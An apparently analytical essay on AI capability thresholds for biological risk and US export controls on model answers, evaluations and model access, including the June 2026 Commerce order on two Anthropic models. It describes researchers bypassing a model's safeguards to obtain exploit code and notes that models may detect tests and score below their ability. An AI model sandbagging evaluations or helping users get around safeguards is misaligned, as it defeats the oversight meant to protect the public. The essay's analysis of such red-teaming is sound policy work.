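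A model could reach one company's level and miss another's, even though the levels sound alike. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. For CB-2, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which should make the same model's uplift look somewhat smaller. Google's level also depends on expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. Uplift trials don't measure either of these. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because so little historical and empirical data is available.

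None of the wording sets a number like those in the table above. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". Without a fixed score, the companies can take account of new evidence and better tests, but an outsider with the full results could not work out the finding.

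### Findings made as a precaution

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an early case of a company applying stricter protections without having established that a model had crossed a capability threshold. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, Anthropic could not rule out that the model provided enough uplift to require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It released the model with those protections in place.

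OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the system as High capability in biology as a precaution, although it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the same reasoning to hacking in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model.

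Anthropic's findings on CB-1, the lower biological level, became firmer in 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had "likely crossed" CB-1, partly because it could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* points out that the company added protections for both levels anyway.

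In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it wrote in the system card for the two models that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true because a model crosses CB-2 only if it can replace the rare expert. A tool that makes a capable team much faster may still leave the team needing that expert.

However, Anthropic had changed that definition two weeks earlier. Until May 26, CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, not a change of substance. That may be so, and the earlier wording might have produced the same finding. But significant uplift to well-resourced actors sounds closer to the old description than the new one. An official who knew only that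 the model was "below CB-2" would not know which definition Anthropic had applied.

Anthropic also treated uncertainty differently at the two levels. With Claude Opus 4, being unable to rule out the lower level was enough to trigger that level's protections. At the higher level, the formal finding was that the model had not crossed the threshold, even though such judgments rest heavily on a few experts, as the outside review of Mythos 5.1 later observed of a similar conclusion. gentic.news argues that poor measurement biases findings toward "not crossed" and proposes intermediate warning levels, similar to Google's alert thresholds, to counter this. The argument has some force, but because Anthropic added protections at both levels, the bias affected the formal finding more than the safeguards. It would matter much more if a license requirement depended on that finding.

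### Why a finding is not yet a legal fact

The most obvious difficulty is that the company under scrutiny makes the finding. Companies' safety frameworks are largely voluntary, and each company writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and interprets the results. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. A government testing body could make the finding instead, but it would face most of the same technical problems.

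The companies also keep these frameworks separate from their legal obligations. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in other documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, draws on legal guidance and requirements and includes CBRN among its categories of systemic risk. A court or agency that borrowed the term "High" or "CB-1" would give legal effect to words the companies wrote for another purpose.

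A company may rate a model "High" because tests showed a dangerous capability, or because it could not rule one out and preferred to be careful. Both are good reasons to add safeguards, but they are not equally good reasons to deny the model to a hospital in another country. The label doesn't show which reason applied, so an official would have to read the full report to find out.

Safeguards can also change the result without much change to the underlying model's knowledge. Gupta and colleagues report that, after the radiological part of their study showed material uplift, Amazon added targeted training data and updated the model's content moderation system. When Amazon repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The positive and negative findings for the same product line could therefore both be correct.

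Where the safeguards are matters for export decisions. A moderation system running on the company's servers protects a customer-facing service but might not accompany a copy of the model weights. Google notes that anyone who obtains the weights may also be able to remove safeguards trained into the model. A reassuring finding about a chatbot therefore can't be used to judge the risk of exporting the weights. If the model was tested without safeguards, the finding may overstate the risk of a supervised subscription.

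A result also reflects how hard the testers worked to draw out what the model can do. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026). It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. Google tries to add suitable software tools and extra computing power in its tests, so that they reflect the systems people will later build with the model. Even so, a negative finding always depends on the tools and effort used in the test.

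It can also be unclear which version of a model a finding covers. Google assesses a new model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases to small groups. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk. This is a practical way to avoid retesting every minor update, but it means some versions are released under a finding about an earlier one. Trials can have the same problem. During their eight-week laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as those models came out. Their estimate is for access to a changing set of models, so it can't be used to classify any one of them.

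Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy warns that AI systems "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The warning is about sabotage by AI systems, but the problem would also affect biology evaluations. If a model performs worse on questions that look like a weapons evaluation than on the same questions from an ordinary user, the test will understate its capability. Because a model can score below its real ability more easily than above it, a finding that it falls below a threshold is less reliable than a finding that it exceeds one.

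### When precaution is enough

Someone who favors acting on precautionary findings can accept all this and still argue against waiting for better evidence. The laboratory trial took almost eight months from start to publication, and its main result was still inconclusive. If a model could contribute to a catastrophe, a company that insists on proof before adding safeguards may add them too late.

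Suppose that overlooking a dangerous model would be L times as bad as restricting a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when p × L > 1 − p, which means p > 1 ÷ (1 + L). A "more likely than not" rule therefore makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad (L = 1), and a 5% rule makes sense if L is 19. If doubling novices' success is what makes a model dangerous, the trial's 13% probability would justify a restriction for anyone who thinks L is above about 7. That does not seem an extreme view of a possible pandemic, although L depends on how much harm the restriction would do and how much danger it would prevent.

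"Cannot rule out" becomes easier to satisfy as the evidence gets worse. If the trial's interval had been twice as wide on the logarithmic scale, with the same midpoint, the estimated chance of a doubling would have risen from 13% to about 29%. If the interval had been half as wide, the chance would have fallen to about 1%, and the models would have passed under the 5% rule. A developer that runs a small, poor study is therefore more likely to get a precautionary finding than one that runs a good study. This is fair enough when the developer can pay for more testing, since it gives the developer a reason to do so, but it is less fair to a university laboratory whose model nobody has tested. Precautionary findings are easier to defend if they come with a stated probability and a review date.

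A documented finding that a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" could help meet some legal standards. Under the EAR, BIS can put an organization on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts, that the organization poses a significant risk of involvement in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS can also send an is-informed letter where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a biological weapons program. The finding could be relevant under both standards because they concern risk, but BIS would also need some reason to worry about the recipient or the transaction.

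Penalties require stronger evidence. To impose a civil penalty, the government generally has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. If the violation depended on how much uplift a model gives, the laboratory trial would support a claim that the models helped novices, but not a claim that they raised success by half. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a finding that a company made because it was unsure whether a model had a capability cannot meet that standard.

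The evidence the government needs depends on what the rule requires it to prove. If a license requirement applied to models that double novices' success, BIS would have to show that a model does so. If it applied to any model that the developer had placed at a named level, even as a precaution, BIS would only have to show that the developer had placed it there, and the system card would usually be enough.

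The second rule would be much easier to enforce, but it would change developers' incentives when they make the finding. A developer that calls a model High as a precaution today has to add safeguards. If it also lost foreign customers as a result, it would have a reason to demand stronger evidence before calling a model High, or to rewrite the definition.

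## Whether a model's answers and test records are controlled technology

Export law already controls some information that an AI model can produce. If an engineer in Boston needs a license to email an unpublished method for producing a listed toxin to a colleague abroad, a company probably needs one before its chatbot sends the same method to the same person. This requires no threshold finding or special rule about AI. The need for a license depends on whether the answer concerns an item on a control list, whether the information is "required" to make that item, whether the information is already public, and who receives it.

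BIS adopted the current definitions of "export", "release" and "published" in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), before chatbots could discuss virology. The definitions still seem to apply to a model's answers, because they cover information whatever its source. The Law Reform Institute, a US organization that works on AI policy and export controls, makes this argument in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* and points out that a missile schematic is just as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. The definitions are harder to apply to an actual answer about biology.

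### Listed agents, toxins and equipment

The Commerce Control List mostly names pathogens and toxins one by one. Those that affect people and animals are in ECCN 1C351, plant pathogens are in 1C354, and genetic elements and genetically modified organisms are in 1C353. The main entry for technology to develop or produce these items is 1E001, and 1E351 covers other related technology.

BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) shows how the naming works in practice. After the Australia Group agreed to control the toxin neosaxitoxin, BIS gave it its own line in 1C351. This moved the toxins below it down one place, so BIS also had to correct references to ricin and saxitoxin in several other provisions.

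The entry for genetic elements, 1C353, is broader. MIT's *Export Control Human and Animal Materials Pathogens Quick Guide* (2021, updated April 2026) applies it to genetic elements that are specific to a listed virus or bacterium, and to those likely to increase an organism's capacity to be used to cause disease deliberately. The guide classifies other genetic elements as EAR99, the label for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list. EAR99 items usually need no license.

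The list also includes some equipment and software. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a forum post by a lawyer, gives the example of software for DNA synthesizers that can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data.

Controlling agents by name works least well for new ones. Anthropic's higher biological threshold, CB-2, concerns help with developing new weapons, and a list can't include the name of an agent that nobody has made yet. The broader part of 1C353 might cover some new agents. For agents it does not cover, a model could give very dangerous advice without giving any technology "required" for a listed agent.

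The ITAR may fill part of this gap, and a company has to check them anyway, because the EAR do not cover items that the State Department exclusively controls. According to *Controlled Items*, an Oregon Health & Science University guide, the ITAR cover biological agents specifically developed or modified to cause more casualties in people or livestock, degrade equipment or damage crops. They also cover related "technical data", meaning information necessary to design, develop, produce or operate a military item. A natural pathogen on the Commerce list would normally stay under the EAR, but the ITAR would apply if someone altered it to make it a better weapon.

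This definition depends on the purpose of the change, which makes it hard to apply to a chatbot's answer. A vaccine researcher and a safety evaluator could ask about the same change to the same virus and get the same reply. But the evaluator is testing for weapons risk and may have mentioned a weapon in the prompt, which would make it easier for an official to call the reply technical data. The definition does not make clear whether the wording of a question can change the legal status of the answer.

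### What "required" leaves out

The EAR define technology as "necessary" information in any form, including conversations and diagrams. But the list entries control only the part "required" for a listed item, which BIS defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

BIS gives the example of a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer can reach at most 399 MHz with methods A, B and C, but can reach 400 MHz by adding methods D and E. Only D and E are "required", even though the manufacturer uses all five methods.

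Pathogens have no technical threshold like 400 MHz. When an entry sets no technical parameter, BIS uses the ordinary dictionary definition of the item. For a listed virus, the controlled characteristic is presumably just its identity as that virus, so the "required" technology would be whatever is peculiar to making it rather than a harmless relative. Growing healthy cells and keeping cultures free of contamination are necessary for making either virus, so they resemble methods A, B and C.

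However, information can remain controlled even when it also has an innocent use. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*, technology required for a controlled product stays controlled even when it also applies to a product under looser controls. If a production step is peculiar to a listed toxin, the EAR control it even if the person asking about it wants to make an antidote.

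The harmless virus in Hong and colleagues' trial could stand in for a dangerous one because working with either takes many of the same skills, but the word "required" tends to exclude those shared skills from controlled technology. A safe, well-designed trial could therefore find a large uplift from a model that had given nobody any controlled technology. The Virology Capabilities Test has the same limitation because it leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

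Planning advice also fits the definition poorly. Advice on recruiting a team, raising money or avoiding attention could help an attacker a great deal without being information about how to develop or produce the agent. It doesn't fit "use" well either, because BIS defines the "use" of an item as operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it, which suits equipment such as a fermenter better than a virus.

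Information that is necessary but not "required" can still be subject to the EAR if it is unpublished. It would usually be EAR99 technology, which rarely needs a license unless a catch-all control applies.

### An invented evaluation report

Suppose a developer asks experts to grade how much 200 of a new model's answers would help a novice. The model does very well on troubleshooting and planning. The developer's lawyer then checks the same answers to see which of them are controlled under the EAR.

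| Subject of the answers | Number | Help to a novice | Probable status under the EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting routine laboratory work | 120 | High | Not "required" for a listed item |
| Planning the order of work, staff and budget | 60 | High | Not "required" for a listed item |
| Operating equipment, taken from a manual on a public website | 19 | Moderate | Published, so outside the EAR |
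| An accurate, unpublished detail about producing a listed toxin | 1 | None, because the step was already easy | Probably controlled |

The developer could reasonably base a threshold finding on the 180 answers about troubleshooting and planning, while the lawyer would worry about the single answer on the toxin. If the next version improved on those 180 answers and refused to give the toxin answer, it would provide more uplift without the export problem.

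The lawyer could not dismiss the answer about the toxin as trivial. BIS explains "required" with the example of military aircraft, where the controls cover any technology peculiar to making the aircraft "for military use", "regardless of significance". By the same reasoning, the controls could cover a minor detail about a listed toxin, even one that helps nobody.

If the detail were wrong, it arguably wouldn't be technology at all, because a false instruction isn't necessary for producing anything. But the developer would need an experiment, or an expert who already knew the right answer, to find out.

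The legal test makes more sense for state weapons programs, which it was designed for, than for novices. A state program with trained staff gains little from general laboratory advice but may lack an unpublished production detail. For novices, the general advice is probably more useful.

### Whether a synthesis of public facts is published

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, treats unclassified technology as "published" once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Technology counts as published if someone puts it in a public library, posts it on an open website, or submits it in a manuscript to a journal with the intention that it will become public if the journal accepts it. Language models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers repeat published information, and those answers are outside the EAR even if they are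 dangerous.

The dispute is about answers that combine public facts in a new way. For example, a model might draw on ten papers to write instructions that appear in none of them. In Just Security, the Law Reform Institute argues that such a synthesis can be new controlled information because nobody had published it in that form. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel agree, but their support is not independent because Khawam and Schnabel hold senior positions at the institute.

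A developer could reply that nothing in the answer was secret, and the EAR's wording gives some support to both sides. "Required" technology is "only that portion" peculiarly responsible for a controlled characteristic, which suggests assessing each statement in the answer separately. If nine statements come from journals and the tenth is the model's own inference, only the tenth could be controlled. But BIS lists "plans" among the forms that technology can take, and a plan contains more information than the same facts in no particular order. On that view, the selection and order of the ten statements could be controlled too.

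Treating the whole answer as new information better reflects how uplift works, because much of the models' help in Zhang and colleagues' study may have come from finding the right material. But this reading would also cover a consultant's private literature review, and it would leave people unsure how much rearranging turns public facts into controlled technology. Checking each statement separately is easier to apply, but it would miss much of what makes a synthesis useful.

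Developers might also argue that anyone can subscribe to a chatbot, so its answers are available to the public. The exclusion does cover subscriptions open without restriction to any individual who wants the published information. The institute responds that a reply written for one person is not a publication. Safeguards weaken the argument further, because a company can hardly claim that information is available without restriction if its model refuses most people who ask for it.

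The ITAR exclusion for information in the "public domain" is narrower than the EAR's. It depends on specific channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. Information on a public website can therefore be outside the EAR but still not meet the ITAR standard.

Governments have faced a similar problem with research papers. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* recounts that in 2012 the Dutch government interpreted European export rules as requiring a license before *Science* could publish information on the genetic modification of H5N1 influenza. Under the current US EAR, the researchers could probably have submitted the same manuscript to a journal without a license, as long as they intended it to become public.

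BIS can narrow the exclusion for published information. Computer files for making certain firearms stay subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a machine that can produce the weapon. BIS has no similar exception for biology, and creating one would raise constitutional questions because US law strongly protects speech, including scientific publication.

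### The Law Reform Institute's tests

The institute has also tested whether ordinary chatbots produce controlled information. It worked with an expert who had previously classified items for the State Department. The testers asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of military items and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. The institute reports in Just Security that every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

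The institute describes the results as a proof of concept, not a benchmark, so they do not show how often models do this. The testers did not build any of the items to check whether the answers were accurate, and "probably" is one expert's judgment. The institute sensibly has not named the categories, to avoid giving people a guide to evading the rules, but outsiders therefore cannot tell whether they included biological agents. The tests are reasonable evidence that a public chatbot can give out controlled military information, but they do not establish that this happens in biology.

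The institute thinks a determined adversary would get far more, and it cites research in which professional testers got past safeguards more than 70% of the time. It may be right, but someone who gets past a safeguard doesn't necessarily get accurate controlled information, because the model may not be able to produce any.

### Who counts as the exporter

If a model's answer contains controlled technology, someone is responsible for exporting it. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The institute argues that when a model is available only through its developer's service, the developer is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use, while a foreign user only receives the information. Civil liability under the EAR is strict, so the developer could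 be liable even if a user had tricked the model into answering.

The argument is persuasive, but the institute may understate the user's responsibility. Under BIS's definition of "release", causing a release of technology "to yourself or another person" requires the same authorization as an export would. This seems to cover someone who deliberately extracts controlled technology from a chatbot. It wouldn't remove the company's responsibility, and the US government can enforce its rules much more easily against a company in California than against an anonymous user abroad.

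A company that accepts responsibility then has to decide whether it may send each answer, which depends heavily on the recipient. In the institute's examples, the same information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. A chatbot cannot reliably tell these recipients apart, because users can hide their location and lie about their nationality.

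Filtering by content is not much easier. Imagine that 100 answers out of a million on biology contain controlled technology, and that a filter catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- it correctly flags 100 × 0.95 = 95 answers;
- it wrongly flags 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 answers;
- it misses 5 controlled answers.

Fewer than 1% of the flagged answers would be controlled. If an expert needed two hours to classify each one, checking them all would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year. The company would still be liable for the five controlled answers the filter missed. If it instead blocked everything the filter flagged, it would refuse about 105 answers for every controlled one it stopped.

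The institute concludes that blanket refusals across all the technologies covered by the EAR and ITAR would make models much less useful for legitimate work. It proposes stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest. Biology seems well suited to strict treatment because the lists of agents are fairly short and the possible harm is great.

### When the evaluations are exports

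The rules that might stop a chatbot from giving controlled information to foreigners also apply to the people who test it. A biological evaluation can produce hazardous prompts, answers to them and reports that interpret the answers. Many of the specialists who write and read this material are not American, and developers also use outside testers such as Deloitte, Nemesys Insights and the British government's AI institute.

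Bloomfield and colleagues give several examples of possible exports. A Canadian at a US laboratory might write prompts meant to get a model to give a method for making ricin. An American evaluator might send testing protocols on weaponizing anthrax to a British employee of the developer, or a European academic at a US university might analyze the final report. If the developer then improves its safeguards, discussing the changes may involve further transfers.

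The Canadian's example is the least clear. If she writes the prompt from her own knowledge, she has not received anything. The deemed export would happen when the model's answer, or a colleague's correction, gives her controlled technology that she did not already have. But once her prompt is in the United States, it is subject to the EAR like other items there, and emailing it to London could be an ordinary export.

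Much of an evaluation is outside the export-control rules. A score of 80% on a virology test does not help anyone produce a virus, so it does not count as "technology" under them. A developer can usually send a foreign government its scores and threshold finding, but may need a license to send the transcripts that would let the government check those results.

Under BIS's rules, technology from fundamental research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it, but becomes subject to the EAR once they decide to keep it restricted. Evaluators have good reason to keep the most dangerous answers confidential, but doing so may bring those answers under the EAR.

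The license requirement depends on the evaluator's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The table shows the usual requirement for people who read the same controlled material at a San Francisco office.

| Evaluator | Technology for a listed agent, under the EAR | Technical data on a military agent, under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or permanent resident | No export | No export |
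| Citizen of Canada or Britain | Usually no license | State Department authorization |
| Citizen of a country outside the Australia Group | License, unless an exception applies | State Department authorization |

The EAR have become easier for allied evaluators to comply with. In December 2023, BIS removed certain license requirements for allied and partner countries and made license exceptions more widely available to them (Federal Register, 2023). However, the exception for foreign government agencies covers only official use, so a commercial testing firm could not rely on it.

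A foreign testing organization also faces limits on what it can do with material it has lawfully received. If a British firm shows controlled technology to an employee from a third country, that can count as a reexport to that country. BIS makes exceptions, for example where the firm knows that the United States would have allowed an export to the employee's country without a license. Storing properly encrypted files abroad does not count as an export, provided the company does not intentionally keep them in China or certain other countries. This helps with storage, but evaluators still have to decrypt the files to read them.

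The ITAR are much less flexible. A developer can limit the material to US persons and lose some of the best specialists, or it can apply to the State Department for authorization. Bloomfield and colleagues note that competition pushes companies to finish an evaluation within weeks, which may be less time than a first authorization takes. A multiyear authorization would help with a stable team, but not with a specialist the developer decides to consult halfway through a test.

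Developers have a similar problem with their own employees. Many staff are foreign nationals, and staff often use new models before the developer has added all the safeguards. In Just Security, the Law Reform Institute recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. Under such a plan, a developer would screen staff, restrict access, log what people ask the internal models and audit regularly. This seems workable for internal use because a company knows who its employees are.

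### General authorizations and a safe harbor

In a submission to the White House on October 27, 2025, OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general authorizations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licenses.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose something similar, with more conditions. They want BIS and the State Department to issue guidance on which licenses evaluators need, set guaranteed response times for their applications, and confirm that good-faith testing does not break the ban on assisting weapons work. They also propose a safe harbor, made up of a license exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organizations could then share controlled material with foreign specialists without a separate license each time.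 The conditions might include:

- limiting the exception to people from specified low-risk countries;
- screening staff and following biosecurity protocols;
- keeping records of evaluations for the government to review;
- regular audits.

The safe harbor's ITAR exemption would probably matter more than its EAR exception. If the low-risk countries were mostly members of the Australia Group, the EAR exception would add little, because their citizens can already receive much of this material without a license. Under the ITAR, even close allies need authorization. The ITAR exemption is also riskier, because it concerns biological agents modified to do more harm.

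It is hard to tell how much the current rules slow testing. OpenAI's request is evidence that at least one large developer considers them a real obstacle, although a company has obvious reasons to ask for lighter regulation. Bloomfield and colleagues describe no evaluation that the rules delayed and no developer that the government penalized over one. The effect may be mostly invisible, for example if a developer follows its lawyers' advice to leave foreign experts out of a test.

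Export controls can also encourage testing, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. If a company is liable when its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, it has a reason to find out beforehand whether the model can do so. Civil liability is strict, so the company would be liable even if it had chosen not to test. But this incentive covers only controlled information, not uplift in general. In the invented report, it would give the developer a reason to find and block the one answer about the toxin, but not the other 199.

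A safe harbor for evaluations would not have to weaken this incentive. The government could let approved evaluators share test material while still holding the company liable for what its public model sends to users. This looks better than strictly regulating both evaluation and public use, or exempting both.

### Guidance up to December 2026

Neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have issued guidance on model answers or biological evaluations since these proposals. BIS has continued to focus on computing power. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes guidance of May 31, 2026, on chips for companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. In separate guidance, BIS warns US persons about helping companies from those countries train AI models. Neither guidance document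 helps a developer decide whether an answer about a toxin is controlled.

The closest thing to an official position is the June 2026 letter that restricted two of Anthropic's models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter treated remote access to a model as a "release" under the EAR. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. That advice would not have exempted an answer containing controlled technology, but the letter restricted access regardless of what the models' answers contained.

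The letter also described the models as "necessary" for developing, producing or using items under Commerce's jurisdiction, whereas the EAR use the word "required". Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify those items. Nobody can work out which information is "peculiarly responsible" for an item's controlled characteristics without knowing the item, so other developers could not use the letter to classify their own models' answers.

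## Whether a model, or access to it, can be the controlled item

Most of the answers that provide biological uplift contain no controlled technology, so export law would not cover most uplift if it applied only to individual answers. The alternative is to require a license for the model itself or for access to it. The US government first did this in June 2026, when it restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A disputed test result about hacking led to the order, but a biological result would have raised the same legal questions.

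### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software against hackers.

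Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House.

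At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including in Anthropic's own offices. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, says the shutdown happened before midnight.

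Allies also lost access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Commerce made no exception for foreign evaluators either, although Britain's AI institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

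On June 26, Lutnick relaxed part of the order in a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic could now release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time.

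Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense because the government could name every organization that would receive it. Fable 5 was for anyone with an account, so its safety depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got around.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Commerce withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

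Mythos 5 had never been available to the public, though CyberScoop reported that both models would be publicly available again. Anthropic announced on July 1 that it had restored access to both models. It specified that it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations and was still working with the government to expand access to other partners, domestic and foreign.

In August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code but could not prompt it directly, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). According to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still offered its Mythos models in late November only to organizations it had vetted, including life scientists who applied through a verification program.

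CyberScoop was therefore right about Fable 5 but wrong about Mythos 5. From June 30, a foreign laboratory needed no license under the June order to use Mythos 5, but it did need Anthropic's approval. In August, Anthropic was still working with the government to add partners.

### What the bypass showed

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration issued the order as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

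Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and it called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

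This comparison is close to an uplift estimate with other AI models as the baseline. On these vulnerabilities, getting around Fable's safeguards seems to have given a user nothing that other models would not. The comparison shows less about what else the same technique might have produced. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls the best model in the world at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official could accept all of Anthropic's results and still worry that a user who got around one safeguard would get around others.

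That worry is reasonable, but no government test in the public record supports Sacks's much stronger claim about a cyber weapon. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but it has at least named the models it compared and given the results. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account, and strong safeguards can still have gaps.

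The way Anthropic sets its safeguards makes the bypass harder to interpret. The company blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin unusually wide for Fable 5. Someone can therefore get around the safeguards and obtain nothing dangerous, which Anthropic says is what happened.

Biological safeguards can produce the same confusion. If a developer blocks most questions about virology, a tester may find a way to get ordinary advice on growing cells and accurately report that the safeguards failed. The more harmless questions a developer blocks, the more failures of this kind testers will find. An agency that restricted models whenever someone reported a bypass would therefore be hardest on the most cautious developers. The agency would need to know how much the bypass adds to what people can already do, which is why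 Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses partly by "capability gain" over existing tools.

Four members of the House of Representatives raised much the same point with Lutnick on June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the capability that concerned Commerce, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked which technical evaluations the order was based on and what Anthropic would have to do to have it lifted. Lutnick had addressed none of this in the June 12 letter, so other developers could not tell how serious a test result must be to lead to an order.

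### The two authorities

Commerce acted through an is-informed letter, so it did not have to write a list entry or a public rule. It cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR and section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA as its authority.

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for specific transactions when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order was far broader. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it applied to all foreign nationals, and that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for a finding of risk. But it calls it unprecedented to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign person, regardless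 of country or end use.

Commerce could defend the breadth by arguing that diversion usually goes through somebody who looks harmless, since a Chinese intelligence service is unlikely to open an account in its own name. Semafor reports that US officials were concerned about Anthropic releasing Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Section 744.22(b) fits that concern fairly well. It fits Anthropic's own foreign engineers less well, because the company knows them and can supervise them. Commerce exempted those engineers two weeks later.

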